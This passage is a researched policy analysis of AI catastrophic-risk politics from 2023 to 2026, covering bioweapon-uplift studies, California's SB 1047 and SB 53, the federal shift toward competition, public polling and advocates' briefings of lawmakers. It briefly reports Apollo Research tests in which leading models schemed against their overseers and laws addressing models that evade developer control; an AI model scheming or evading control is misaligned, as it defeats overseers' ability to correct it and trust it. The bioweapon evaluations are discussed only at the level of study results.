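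Critics also suspected self-interest, because the movement's donors often had personal and financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Robin Hanson, an economist who once belonged to the movement, said many of its members would prefer an industry with fewer and more closely watched companies. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, thought the people who warned him about extinction were sincere, but he wondered why very few of them asked him to regulate biased facial recognition.

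Alexander Berger, chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that data on possible catastrophes is always limited because they haven't happened yet. He said people had dismissed the foundation's work on pandemics as speculative until COVID-19. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation and an ally of the movement, accused the critics of having rich donors of their own and thought the movement deserved credit for noticing AI years before others. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which a former researcher accused of stressing catastrophes to win grants, said it had worked on large biological threats long before its first grant from Open Philanthropy in 2016.

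Politico showed that one donor had paid for a large share of the people who advised Washington on AI. Some critics would speak only anonymously because they depended on the same money, which is itself a sign of its influence. It is much harder to show that the money changed what legislators thought. The July hearing suggests that it had not changed much by then, since three of the four senators who spoke ignored the biological warning even with its most prominent advocate in front of them. Funded experts probably mattered more when officials were drafting the executive order and needed someone who could propose a threshold. In Kingdon's account of how laws get made, this is ordinary work for policy entrepreneurs, and ordinary industries do it all the time.

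A donor's motives also don't show whether a model would help a terrorist. Raji's objection is more serious because it is about evidence. If the information could already be found with a web search, the chatbot added little, no matter how many fellows repeated the warning.

### Measurement first

Alexander Titus, a biotechnology specialist who had worked at the Defense Department, brought a similar objection to the Senate. On 6 December 2023 he took part in "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", one of the forums that Schumer held to educate senators about AI. In *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus, PhD* (2023), he reported that he had talked to numerous people who were testing whether chatbots could help with biological weapons. All the assessments he had seen indicated that the models could put together useful information. He had asked each team how much of that information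 was already on the internet, and as far as he knew, nobody had yet made the comparison.

Titus wanted researchers to measure uplift by establishing a baseline and then checking whether each new model exceeded it. He did not claim that the danger was imaginary, and he pointed out that nobody can prove a risk is absent. He recommended treating chatbots and biological design tools separately, and he supported stronger screening by companies that make synthetic DNA.

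Titus also described what he called a rarely discussed doomsday scenario, in which frightened legislators restrict AI unnecessarily. Patients would die because new drugs came too late, and people would go hungry because food production had stalled. These harms are as speculative as the attack, and Titus gave no estimate of either. Still, any count of the deaths a rule might prevent should include the deaths it might cause.

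One answer to Titus is that a baseline describes today's models, while Amodei was worried about those of 2025 and 2026. A legislator who waits for proof of significant uplift may get it only after the model is on sale or available online for anyone to copy. Schumer leaned this way in October 2023, when he told reporters that experts disagreed about whether the danger was real, but "when it's that severe, we can't take the risk". Taken literally, his rule would justify action against any scenario that is terrible enough, however weak the evidence for it.

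Amodei and Titus disagreed less than it seems. Both asked Congress to pay for better measurement, and Amodei told the senators that without it any regulator would be a rubber stamp. They differed over whether developers should have to pass tests before anyone knew how good the tests were. Better measurement would help whichever of them was right, so Congress could have funded it first and debated licences later.

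### What the tests found

Researchers then made the comparison Titus had asked for, mostly by having people write plans or answer questions. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had tried an informal version in 2023. RAND and OpenAI published controlled tests in early 2024, and Anthropic reported one in 2025. Active Site, a research organisation, ran its test in a laboratory and published the results in February 2026.

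| Test | Participants | What they did | Compared with internet alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT exercise, 2023 | 9 to 12 students without scientific training | Gathered information and planned | No | Impression that chatbots help |
| RAND, 2024 | 45 people with varied expertise | Wrote plans in teams | Yes | No significant difference in scores |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 students | Answered questions about stages of an attack | Yes | No significant difference |
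| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups | Wrote plans | Yes | Average score of 63% with AI, 25% without |
| Active Site, 2026 | 153 novices | Did laboratory work | Yes | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without completed the core sequence |

The MIT exercise was small but influential. Three groups of students questioned several chatbots, and the organisers concluded that such models would make agents capable of causing a pandemic widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training. Peppin and colleagues point out that the exercise could not show how much the chatbots had added, because none of the students worked without one. It is now useful mainly as a record of what people feared in 2023.

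RAND corrected this fault by randomly giving teams either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. The teams with a chatbot did not produce significantly better plans. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with more than twice as many people and got a similar result, although those who had the model scored slightly higher on average. Marcus, the critic from the May hearing, objected that OpenAI had used too strict a statistical test and so had played down a worrying result. In January 2024 a national commission on biotechnology, which included Titus, concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk because they offered nothing beyond what was already online.

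Peppin and colleagues reviewed this work and found that the available evidence did not support the popular concerns. They stressed that getting information is only an early step. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and must make, test and release a working weapon. By some estimates they cite, about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. They wanted researchers to study the whole process and to examine specialised biological models more closely, although they found the existing models too unreliable to be very dangerous yet.

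The review is a useful correction to the headlines of 2023, but it is only partly reassuring. A small study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had worked on three of the four chatbot tests in the review, so the tests were not fully independent. Several of the review's authors worked for Cohere and Mistral, companies that sell language models and might have to pay for stricter rules. If only 30,000 people can now do the work, a tool that taught it to many more would be what Amodei had warned about. The review's conclusion covers only current models.

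By the following spring the developers were less confident. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including filters that block dangerous biological questions and better protection against theft of the model. The company had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule this out. In its own test, people using a version without the usual refusals wrote plans that scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people who had only the internet. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

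These decisions are better evidence than Amodei's unpublished 2023 study because the companies accepted some disadvantage and explained their reasons publicly. But the developers were still judging their own products, and a precaution of this kind shows only that the company was uncertain. News reports can easily turn "we cannot rule it out" into "the model can do it", much as they shortened Amodei's forecast.

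Active Site's trial is the strongest test so far of whether advice from chatbots gives people practical ability. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that stood in for the main steps of building a virus. About half could use leading chatbots and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. The percentages in the table come to four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it. For most of the novices who had chatbots, access to one did not make up for a lack of training.

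With so few successes, though, a trial of this size had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting even a doubling of the success rate. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69 per cent of that group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a moderate disadvantage to more than a doubling.

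The 2025 and 2026 results are compatible because the tests measured different things. Anthropic graded written plans, which a model trained on a great deal of biology can improve. Active Site watched people handle cells and equipment, which takes many small skills that are hard to learn from text. Tests on novices are also weak evidence of how much a model would help a trained biologist, who already has those skills and might gain more from good advice.

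### Can anyone judge the forecast?

Amodei's forecast of two to three years pointed to the period from July 2025 to July 2026. No known AI-aided biological attack caused mass casualties in that period, but this is weak evidence against the forecast, which was about what models would be able to do, not what terrorists would do with them. The forecast was also conditional on a lack of safeguards, and the leading developers had introduced some.

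Researchers can still test the forecast despite its condition, because they can study a model with its safeguards switched off, as Anthropic did. The phrase "all the missing pieces" is a bigger obstacle. Amodei never said publicly what the pieces were, so only a small circle of people can check how many of them a model now supplies. He also spoke of a "substantial risk", and a forecast that something has a 30 per cent chance of happening is not wrong just because it doesn't happen.

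Many listeners in 2023 understood him to mean that a chatbot would enable an ordinary person to make a biological weapon by about 2025. On that reading, the forecast was too early. Active Site ran its trial almost exactly two years after the hearing, using the best models then on sale, and nearly all the novices failed whether or not they had access to the models. The trial does not show whether this was still true a year later, because developers had released stronger models by then.

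Amodei's more modest claim, that the danger would soon be serious enough to require precautions, held up better. Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards 22 months after he testified, and OpenAI followed two months later. But Amodei runs Anthropic, so its decision is weaker evidence that his forecast was right. For a fairer test, Anthropic could have given its list of missing steps, under seal, to a government laboratory in 2023 and let the laboratory test each new model against it. Congress could have asked for this at the hearing, when Amodei offered the senators a private briefing.

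## California's vetoed bill and the political retreat of 2024 and 2025

The licensing framework that four US senators published in April 2024 never came to a vote. In August, California's legislature passed a bill addressing many of the same dangers, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it in September. Over the next year, the federal government shifted the main focus of its AI policy from safety to competition with China. Polls from these years help show whether the public's alarm faded along with the politicians'.

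### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the general threshold in Biden's executive order, and cost more than $100 million in computing power. An earlier version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, had no minimum cost and also covered smaller models that were likely to perform as well as those above the threshold.

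The main duties concerned "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
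- other harms of comparable severity

Under the bill, the model had to cause the harm or materially help someone else cause it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. This was close to the test Alexander Titus had urged on the US Senate, because a developer would be responsible only for what its model added.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety plan. The developer would also have had to publish a version of the plan without trade secrets or dangerous details. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm and record the tests well enough for outsiders to repeat them. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk.

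From 2026, an outside auditor would check the company every year. The company would have to tell the state's attorney general within 72 hours about dangerous incidents, such as the theft of a model or unrequested behaviour by a model that made critical harm more likely. If a violation harmed someone or created an imminent threat to public safety, a court could fine the company up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. For the cheapest covered model, the first fine could reach about $10 million.

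### The charge of science fiction

Wiener said that governments had a history of waiting for technology to do harm and that California should act first. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, among his supporters. Wiener also presented the bill as modest. According to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, he called it a "commonsense measure" that wrote into law promises the large companies had already made.

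Many of those companies opposed it anyway. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, described staunch resistance in Silicon Valley, including from OpenAI, whose chief executive had suggested federal licences a year earlier. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Washington. The state's chamber of commerce said the bill would have stifled innovation and put California's lead in AI at tremendous risk (CalChamber, 2024). Companies and researchers who publish their models objected more specifically to the requirement that developers take reasonable care to prevent critical harm from copies that other people had altered. The duty to shut a model down applied only to copies that the developer controlled.

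Opponents also accused Wiener of legislating for science fiction. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote to him that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected harms AI was already causing, such as misinformation and discrimination. Her criticism fits some of the bill's supporters better than its text. One of its three sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement of 2023. But the bill did not mention extinction, and two of the three specific harms it listed were weapons attacks and cyberattacks, which governments already prepare for. Only the third, crimes committed by an unsupervised AI, resembled science fiction.

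The opponents' point about evidence was stronger, since the RAND and OpenAI tests published that year had found no significant uplift. But those tests used existing models, and the bill was meant for larger ones. If the larger models had also proved harmless, their developers would have had to pay for tests, audits and paperwork, but could still have released them.

### Newsom's reasons

The Assembly passed the final bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the state Senate agreed 30 to 9 the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Supporters had the two-thirds needed to override him in the Senate but were six votes short in the Assembly, and California's legislature has not overridden a governor for more than forty years. FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists "Consideration of Governor's veto pending" as the bill's last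 action.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve. His main objection was that the bill chose which models to regulate by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, he wrote, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

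The point about specialised models is sound, and Biden's order had addressed it with a lower threshold for biology, but it is a reason for a wider law. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports Wiener's complaint that the governor had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The point about high-risk settings applies to a model that screens job applicants or advises doctors, but not to biological weapons, because a terrorist could use the same general chatbot that helps students with their homework.

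Newsom's message also shows which warnings he found easier to accept. In the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on what he called "specific, known risks" of AI. He named deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people), online privacy and disruption to the workforce. Near the top of the message he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor whose state collects taxes from those companies had an obvious reason to consider the cost of regulating them, as Downs would have expected. The message does not show how much this mattered to him.

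### From safety to opportunity

Donald Trump won the presidency five weeks after the veto and revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance spoke at a summit in Paris, the third in a series that Britain had begun in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and promised that AI would never replace human beings. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying that the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety".

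Vance said that not all concerns about safety "go out the window", according to Hodges (2025), *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, a sympathetic commentary. He also accused authoritarian governments of stealing AI and using it for surveillance, propaganda and military power, and promised to block them, according to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. A listener who accepted his account would want the United States to build faster and guard its models better, and would have less reason to want licences.

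More than 60 countries signed the summit's joint statement, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025). Britain also refused. Three days after the speech, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security rather than bias or free speech. In June, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign rules that burdened American companies.

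Both institutes changed less than their new names suggest. They continued to test whether models could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Officials had dropped the word "safety" but kept the examples that were already national security concerns, which is some evidence that the warning about misuse could survive a change of government.

Politicians in Washington had talked about rivalry with China for years, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek gave them a vivid example when it released a model that came close to OpenAI's best. The American chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. In May Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing on how to win the AI race. Sam Altman of OpenAI told him it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation".

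### Ninety-nine to one

Cruz proposed a freeze on state AI laws. The House had already put a ten-year ban on such laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Under the Senate version, only states that refrained from regulating AI could receive certain federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. Supporters argued that differing state laws would hold back American companies in the competition with China.

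The opposition was unusually broad. Inside Privacy, a blog on technology law, counted 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders led the Republican governors, who were defending their states' power to make laws (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Parents whose children had died after harm online also wrote to Congress. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, was suing the maker of a chatbot she said had pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

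Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had defended Nashville's songwriters at the 2023 hearings, negotiated with Cruz over the last weekend of June. Their compromise would have cut the freeze to five years and exempted some state laws that protected children and performers. She then withdrew from the deal, saying that the provision could let large technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", according to Tech Policy Press. She and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, proposed removing the freeze, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 after four in the morning on 1 July 2025.

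The margin overstates how much the senators agreed. Cruz himself voted to remove the freeze after the compromise failed, and he claimed the compromise could have "passed easily". Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans were protecting particular laws or broadband grants. The exemptions in the compromise are more informative than the final count. To win the votes he lacked, Cruz offered to exempt laws protecting children and musicians' voices. The reported terms contain no exemption for laws about weapons or loss of control, although AI safety advocates had joined the campaign against the freeze. Cruz evidently did not think such an exemption would win him a vote he needed.

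### The narrower law

The defeat of the freeze also helped people worried about catastrophes. If it had passed, California might have had to choose between federal money and SB 53, another bill by Wiener. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. After the veto, he had asked a group of experts to advise him, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 they recommended that the state make developers disclose more about their models, and Wiener built the new bill around disclosure.

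| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations; strictest duties only for companies with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or, except for weapons, $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| Release of a risky model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No general ban; developers publish their safety framework and a summary of their risk assessments |
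| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Largest civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 1047, the bill Newsom rejected, and no lower threshold for specialised models. His main written objection therefore can't have been decisive, unless he thought a crude threshold was acceptable for a law with lighter duties. That would be reasonable, because a company wrongly covered by a disclosure law loses much less than one barred from releasing its product. Although the new law drops the expensive duties, it covers the supposedly fictional danger of loss of control more openly than SB 1047 did. Its definition of catastrophic risk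 includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Anthropic endorsed the bill before Newsom signed it.

The federal campaign against state laws continued. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court.

### Did the public calm down?

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans almost the same question since 2021. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The 2021 question instead referred to AI "computer programs" and explained what they do, so its result is not quite comparable with later ones. The percentages below come from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

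| Survey | More concerned | Equally | More excited | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | A year before ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | ChatGPT is two weeks old |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | Extinction statement; Amodei's testimony |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | California passes SB 1047 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | Senate debates the freeze |
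| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | Sanders proposes a public stake in AI companies |

Public concern about AI jumped in the first half of 2023, and the changes since then have been too small to distinguish from sampling error. By this measure, concern did not fall as politicians retreated.

The total was steady, but age groups moved in opposite directions. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59 to 47. People aged 65 and over, who vote at high rates, were the most concerned group in every survey, so politicians may have faced voters who were slightly more worried than adults overall.

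Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, equal amounts of each, or more good than harm. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share answering "more harm" fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then returned to 39 per cent. The two series do not contradict each other, because someone can be uneasy about AI and still think that it does as much good as harm. But Gallup's figures give some support to the view that alarm eased between the two waves. Neither question mentions catastrophe, and people may have had homework or customer service in mind when they answered.

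In late 2024, 36 per cent of Americans told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing publication. The share was 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent at the end of June, days before the Senate removed the freeze (YouGov, 2025). Over roughly the same months, the share who expected AI to have negative effects on society grew from 34 to 47 per cent. Fear of extinction therefore rose, if anything, in the months after Vance's speech. None of these polls dates from 2023, so they cannot show whether it had fallen since the first wave. A later YouGov survey found 41 per cent, but it asked about "a technology" rather than AI.

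Americans also became more pessimistic about jobs. Gallup found that 79 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 per cent in 2025. Pew, which asked about the next 20 years, found an increase from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in 2026. But in YouGov's polls, only about 35 per cent of workers worried about losing their own job or hours to AI, and that share held steady from 2023 to 2025.

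Very few Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Each month Gallup asks an open question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" From January to July 2026, answers about the advancement of computers or technology reached 1 per cent only in April and stayed below half a per cent in every other month (Gallup, 2026). Some people who worry about AI may have answered "jobs", but answers about unemployment never exceeded 3 per cent. Yet in March 2026, 80 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI.

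In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) found in a survey of about 3,000 registered voters that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of the whole sample named AI as one of their top two issues. The title goes too far, because voters can care about AI without ranking it in their top two. Many people may also say extinction is likely without quite believing it. Which explanation is right makes little difference to a legislator counting votes.

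### Why the politicians retreated

The change of president explains much of the federal retreat, including its timing. It does not explain Newsom's veto, because Newsom is a Democrat and vetoed the bill before the election. It also does not fully explain the change in Britain, where a Labour government renamed the safety institute, though that government had reasons to please Washington.

Industry lobbying fits the Californian case better. The companies lost in the legislature but then had to persuade only the governor, who had national ambitions and a large technology industry in his state. Lobbying was also stronger than in 2023, when the heads of the leading laboratories were asking for regulation. But the freeze on state laws failed even though technology companies favoured it. They seem to have been most successful when their opponents were mainly researchers and advocacy groups, and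 much less so against Republican governors and bereaved parents.

Rivalry with China was probably more a justification for the political retreat than a cause of it. DeepSeek's model appeared only after the veto and after Trump had promised to cancel Biden's executive order on AI. Appeals to that rivalry also failed to save the proposed freeze on state AI laws. Fear of China can also be a reason to regulate. SB 1047, for example, would have required developers to protect their models against well-funded thieves.

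No disaster occurred in 2024 to serve as a focusing event, which weakened Wiener's case for acting early. But alarm had risen in 2023 without a disaster. The lack of disasters therefore explains why alarm did not produce a strong law better than it explains why alarm faded.

Politicians may have retreated partly because the harms they had been warned about had not appeared. Fake videos, Blumenthal's first worry in July 2023, did not noticeably decide the 2024 election, and chatbots had not helped anyone carry out a mass attack. But the period covered by Amodei's forecast had at least eight months left when Americans voted, and there is little direct evidence that politicians reasoned this way. The closest evidence is Newsom's demand for an "empirical trajectory analysis", which he made while insisting that the danger was real.

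All of these pressures were more effective because few voters treated AI as a priority. Half the public was more concerned than excited about AI throughout this period, but a politician who ignored that concern risked few votes. Opponents of the freeze did not need the public to rank AI among its main problems, because they had governors, attorneys general and parents who could pressure individual senators. SB 1047, by contrast, had the support of some famous scientists but no identifiable victims of the harms it was meant to prevent.

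## What advocates found when they briefed lawmakers

Few voters in 2024 and 2025 would have punished a politician for ignoring AI, so people who feared a catastrophe had to win politicians over one at a time. Several of them have published accounts of their private meetings. In Britain, campaigners spoke openly of human extinction and collected more than a hundred politicians' signatures. In Washington, advocates found that congressional staff would listen to warnings about catastrophe, but that meetings soon ended if they talked about stopping the research. Other groups relied less on argument and let officials question chatbots that refused nothing.

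### Briefings in Westminster

ControlAI is a non-profit organisation that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with British politicians, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. She met parliamentarians in 126 of them and only their staff in the other 14. MPs made up 42 per cent of the sample and members of the House of Lords 35 per cent, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament at first, so it began by writing to people it did not know.

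In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of these politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from occasional use of tools such as ChatGPT. One staff member told her ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, so few offices could study AI themselves.

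Her briefings have four main steps:

1. She starts with the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement. If she simply said that AI might cause extinction, she would have to prove it herself, so she hands over the list of names and points out the best-known scientists and company heads. Some politicians suspect the executives of advertising their products. She replies that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.
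2. She explains how developers make an AI system. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but a neural network learns patterns from large amounts of data, and its developers cannot read the result as they would read a program. ControlAI's phrase for this is that AI is "grown, not built". It prepares the listener for the claim that a system may deceive people although nobody programmed it to, which surprised many parliamentarians.
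3. She shows evidence. Her main example is a set of tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, in which leading models schemed against the people in charge of them. She also brings newspaper articles and a YouGov poll that ControlAI helped to run, in which 87 per cent of Britons wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them.
4. She makes one clear request, which is to sign ControlAI's statement. One parliamentarian had interrupted an earlier briefing to ask what he or she could actually do about the problem. García Martínez now mentions the request sooner.

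When ControlAI first showed the statement to staff and MPs, they told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By mid-May 2025, about one in three of the politicians she had met had signed. By February 2026, the statement had more than 100 supporters from across the political spectrum.

The prediction was clearly wrong, but politicians who signed the statement agreed to less than the word "extinction" suggests. The word appears only in a sentence reporting that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and chief executives have called the risk a global priority, and a politician can agree that they said so without sharing their fear. In the next paragraph, the signatories praise specialised AI for its benefits to science and medicine, and warn that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. In the last, they ask the British government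 to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Labour MPs who signed were therefore asking this of their own party's government. The statement does not include a call for prohibition. ControlAI began to press for one later, once politicians knew the subject better.

### Counting the signatures

The fullest assessment of the campaign comes from lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also had the chance to comment on their draft. The reviewers disclose all of this, but their review is not independent, and many of its figures come from ControlAI.

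They count 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, of whom 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. They also report that 48.5 per cent of the politicians who had not already given their support signed after a meeting. Dividing 100 signatures by 126 briefings gives a much higher rate, about four in five, because many people signed without a meeting. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by 5 May, so briefings can account for only about 80 signatures. The other 45 or so politicians must have signed by email or before their meeting started.

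García Martínez's description of the campaign's growth helps explain this. The first ten supporters were the hardest to find. The next 30 or 40 came one briefing after another. After that, supporters introduced their colleagues and the statement spread with less effort. A politician who joins a hundred others takes little risk, so the later signatures are weaker evidence that the briefing itself persuades people. The success rate also rose from one in three to nearly one in two, but this could reflect a better briefing, the longer list of names or a year of news about AI.

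The politicians who agreed to a meeting were probably also more curious about AI than those who ignored the emails. García Martínez at first looked for people with a known interest in the subject, though she later wrote to others.

To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, the reviewers compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and placed its speed at or near the top. That ranking depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures. MPs have more power over legislation, and the result looks different if one counts only them:

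| Campaign | What it wanted | MPs who gave support | Period | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | 5½ years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on the European Union | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask | A climate change law | 412 | 3½ years | About 118 |

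On this count ControlAI was about as fast as Zero Hour and much slower than the other two, but it had a harder start. The other campaigns took up issues that voters and newspapers already knew well, and Boris Johnson joined the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch. ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament, and most members had never considered its subject. This is a good result for a small group, though not an exceptional one.

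The Big Ask also led to a law, the Climate Change Act of 2008. ControlAI's supporters have so far produced two debates in the House of Lords and one amendment. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding emergency powers to a government cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system that threatened severe harm. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The Commons had not considered it when the review appeared. Sponsoring the amendment takes more commitment than signing the statement, because a sponsor has to defend a particular power against objections from ministers and companies, and voting for it against the party's instructions would take even more.

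### Meetings with congressional staff

American advocates had tried something similar earlier. Akash Wasil, who worked for the Center for AI Safety, had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023, at the height of the first alarm. He described them in Orpheus and hath's published conversation *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, where he appears as Orpheus. Most staffers had no firm opinion, though he had expected them to laugh at the idea of extinction as science fiction. Many were grateful to have someone answer basic questions, such as what a large language model is.

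Wasil found that staff members' concern rarely led to action. They would say they were glad someone was thinking about the problem, but they had no plans to work on it and did not expect their member of Congress to do so. A congressional office may have a hundred priorities, and only about one in ten offices was considering leading on AI legislation. He met about four people who cared a great deal about extinction and could help advance a bill. Many of the others asked whether he had a draft bill, which he did not.

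The Center for AI Policy, a separate group with a similar name, did bring a draft bill. It would have required outside audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block a release if an audit was inadequate. The group had 406 meetings with congressional offices between its launch in June 2023 and May 2025. According to Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, offices responded to the audit proposal with respectful interest and invitations to return, whereas talk of banning or pausing superintelligence research tended to produce "blank stares" and a quick end to the meeting. Three offices accepted the group's changes to their own bills, but none of those bills passed. The group has since closed, partly because it lost most of its funding.

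Green-Lowe's remark was an impression from experience, and he acknowledged that his group had not been studying attitudes to a moratorium. He made it in May 2025, more than a year before Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligent AI in Congress.

| | Wasil, 2023 | Center for AI Policy, 2023–2025 | ControlAI in Britain, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 50–70 | 406 | 140 introductory briefings |
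| Usual listener | Congressional staff | Congressional staff | Parliamentarians |
| Main danger described | Global security risks | Catastrophes, including biological weapons and runaway AI progress | Extinction caused by superintelligence |
| Request | Comments on ideas for licensing | Support for mandatory audits | A signature in favour of binding regulation |
| Reported result | About four strong allies | Changes to three bills, none of which passed | More than 100 signatures |

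The British and American reports seem to conflict because the advocates asked for different things. Green-Lowe's listeners reacted badly to a proposed remedy, a ban on research. ControlAI's British statement named a frightening danger but asked for regulation, which is closer to the audits that congressional staff were willing to discuss. Its success therefore does not show that lawmakers in Washington, or even in Westminster, would have welcomed a request for a ban.

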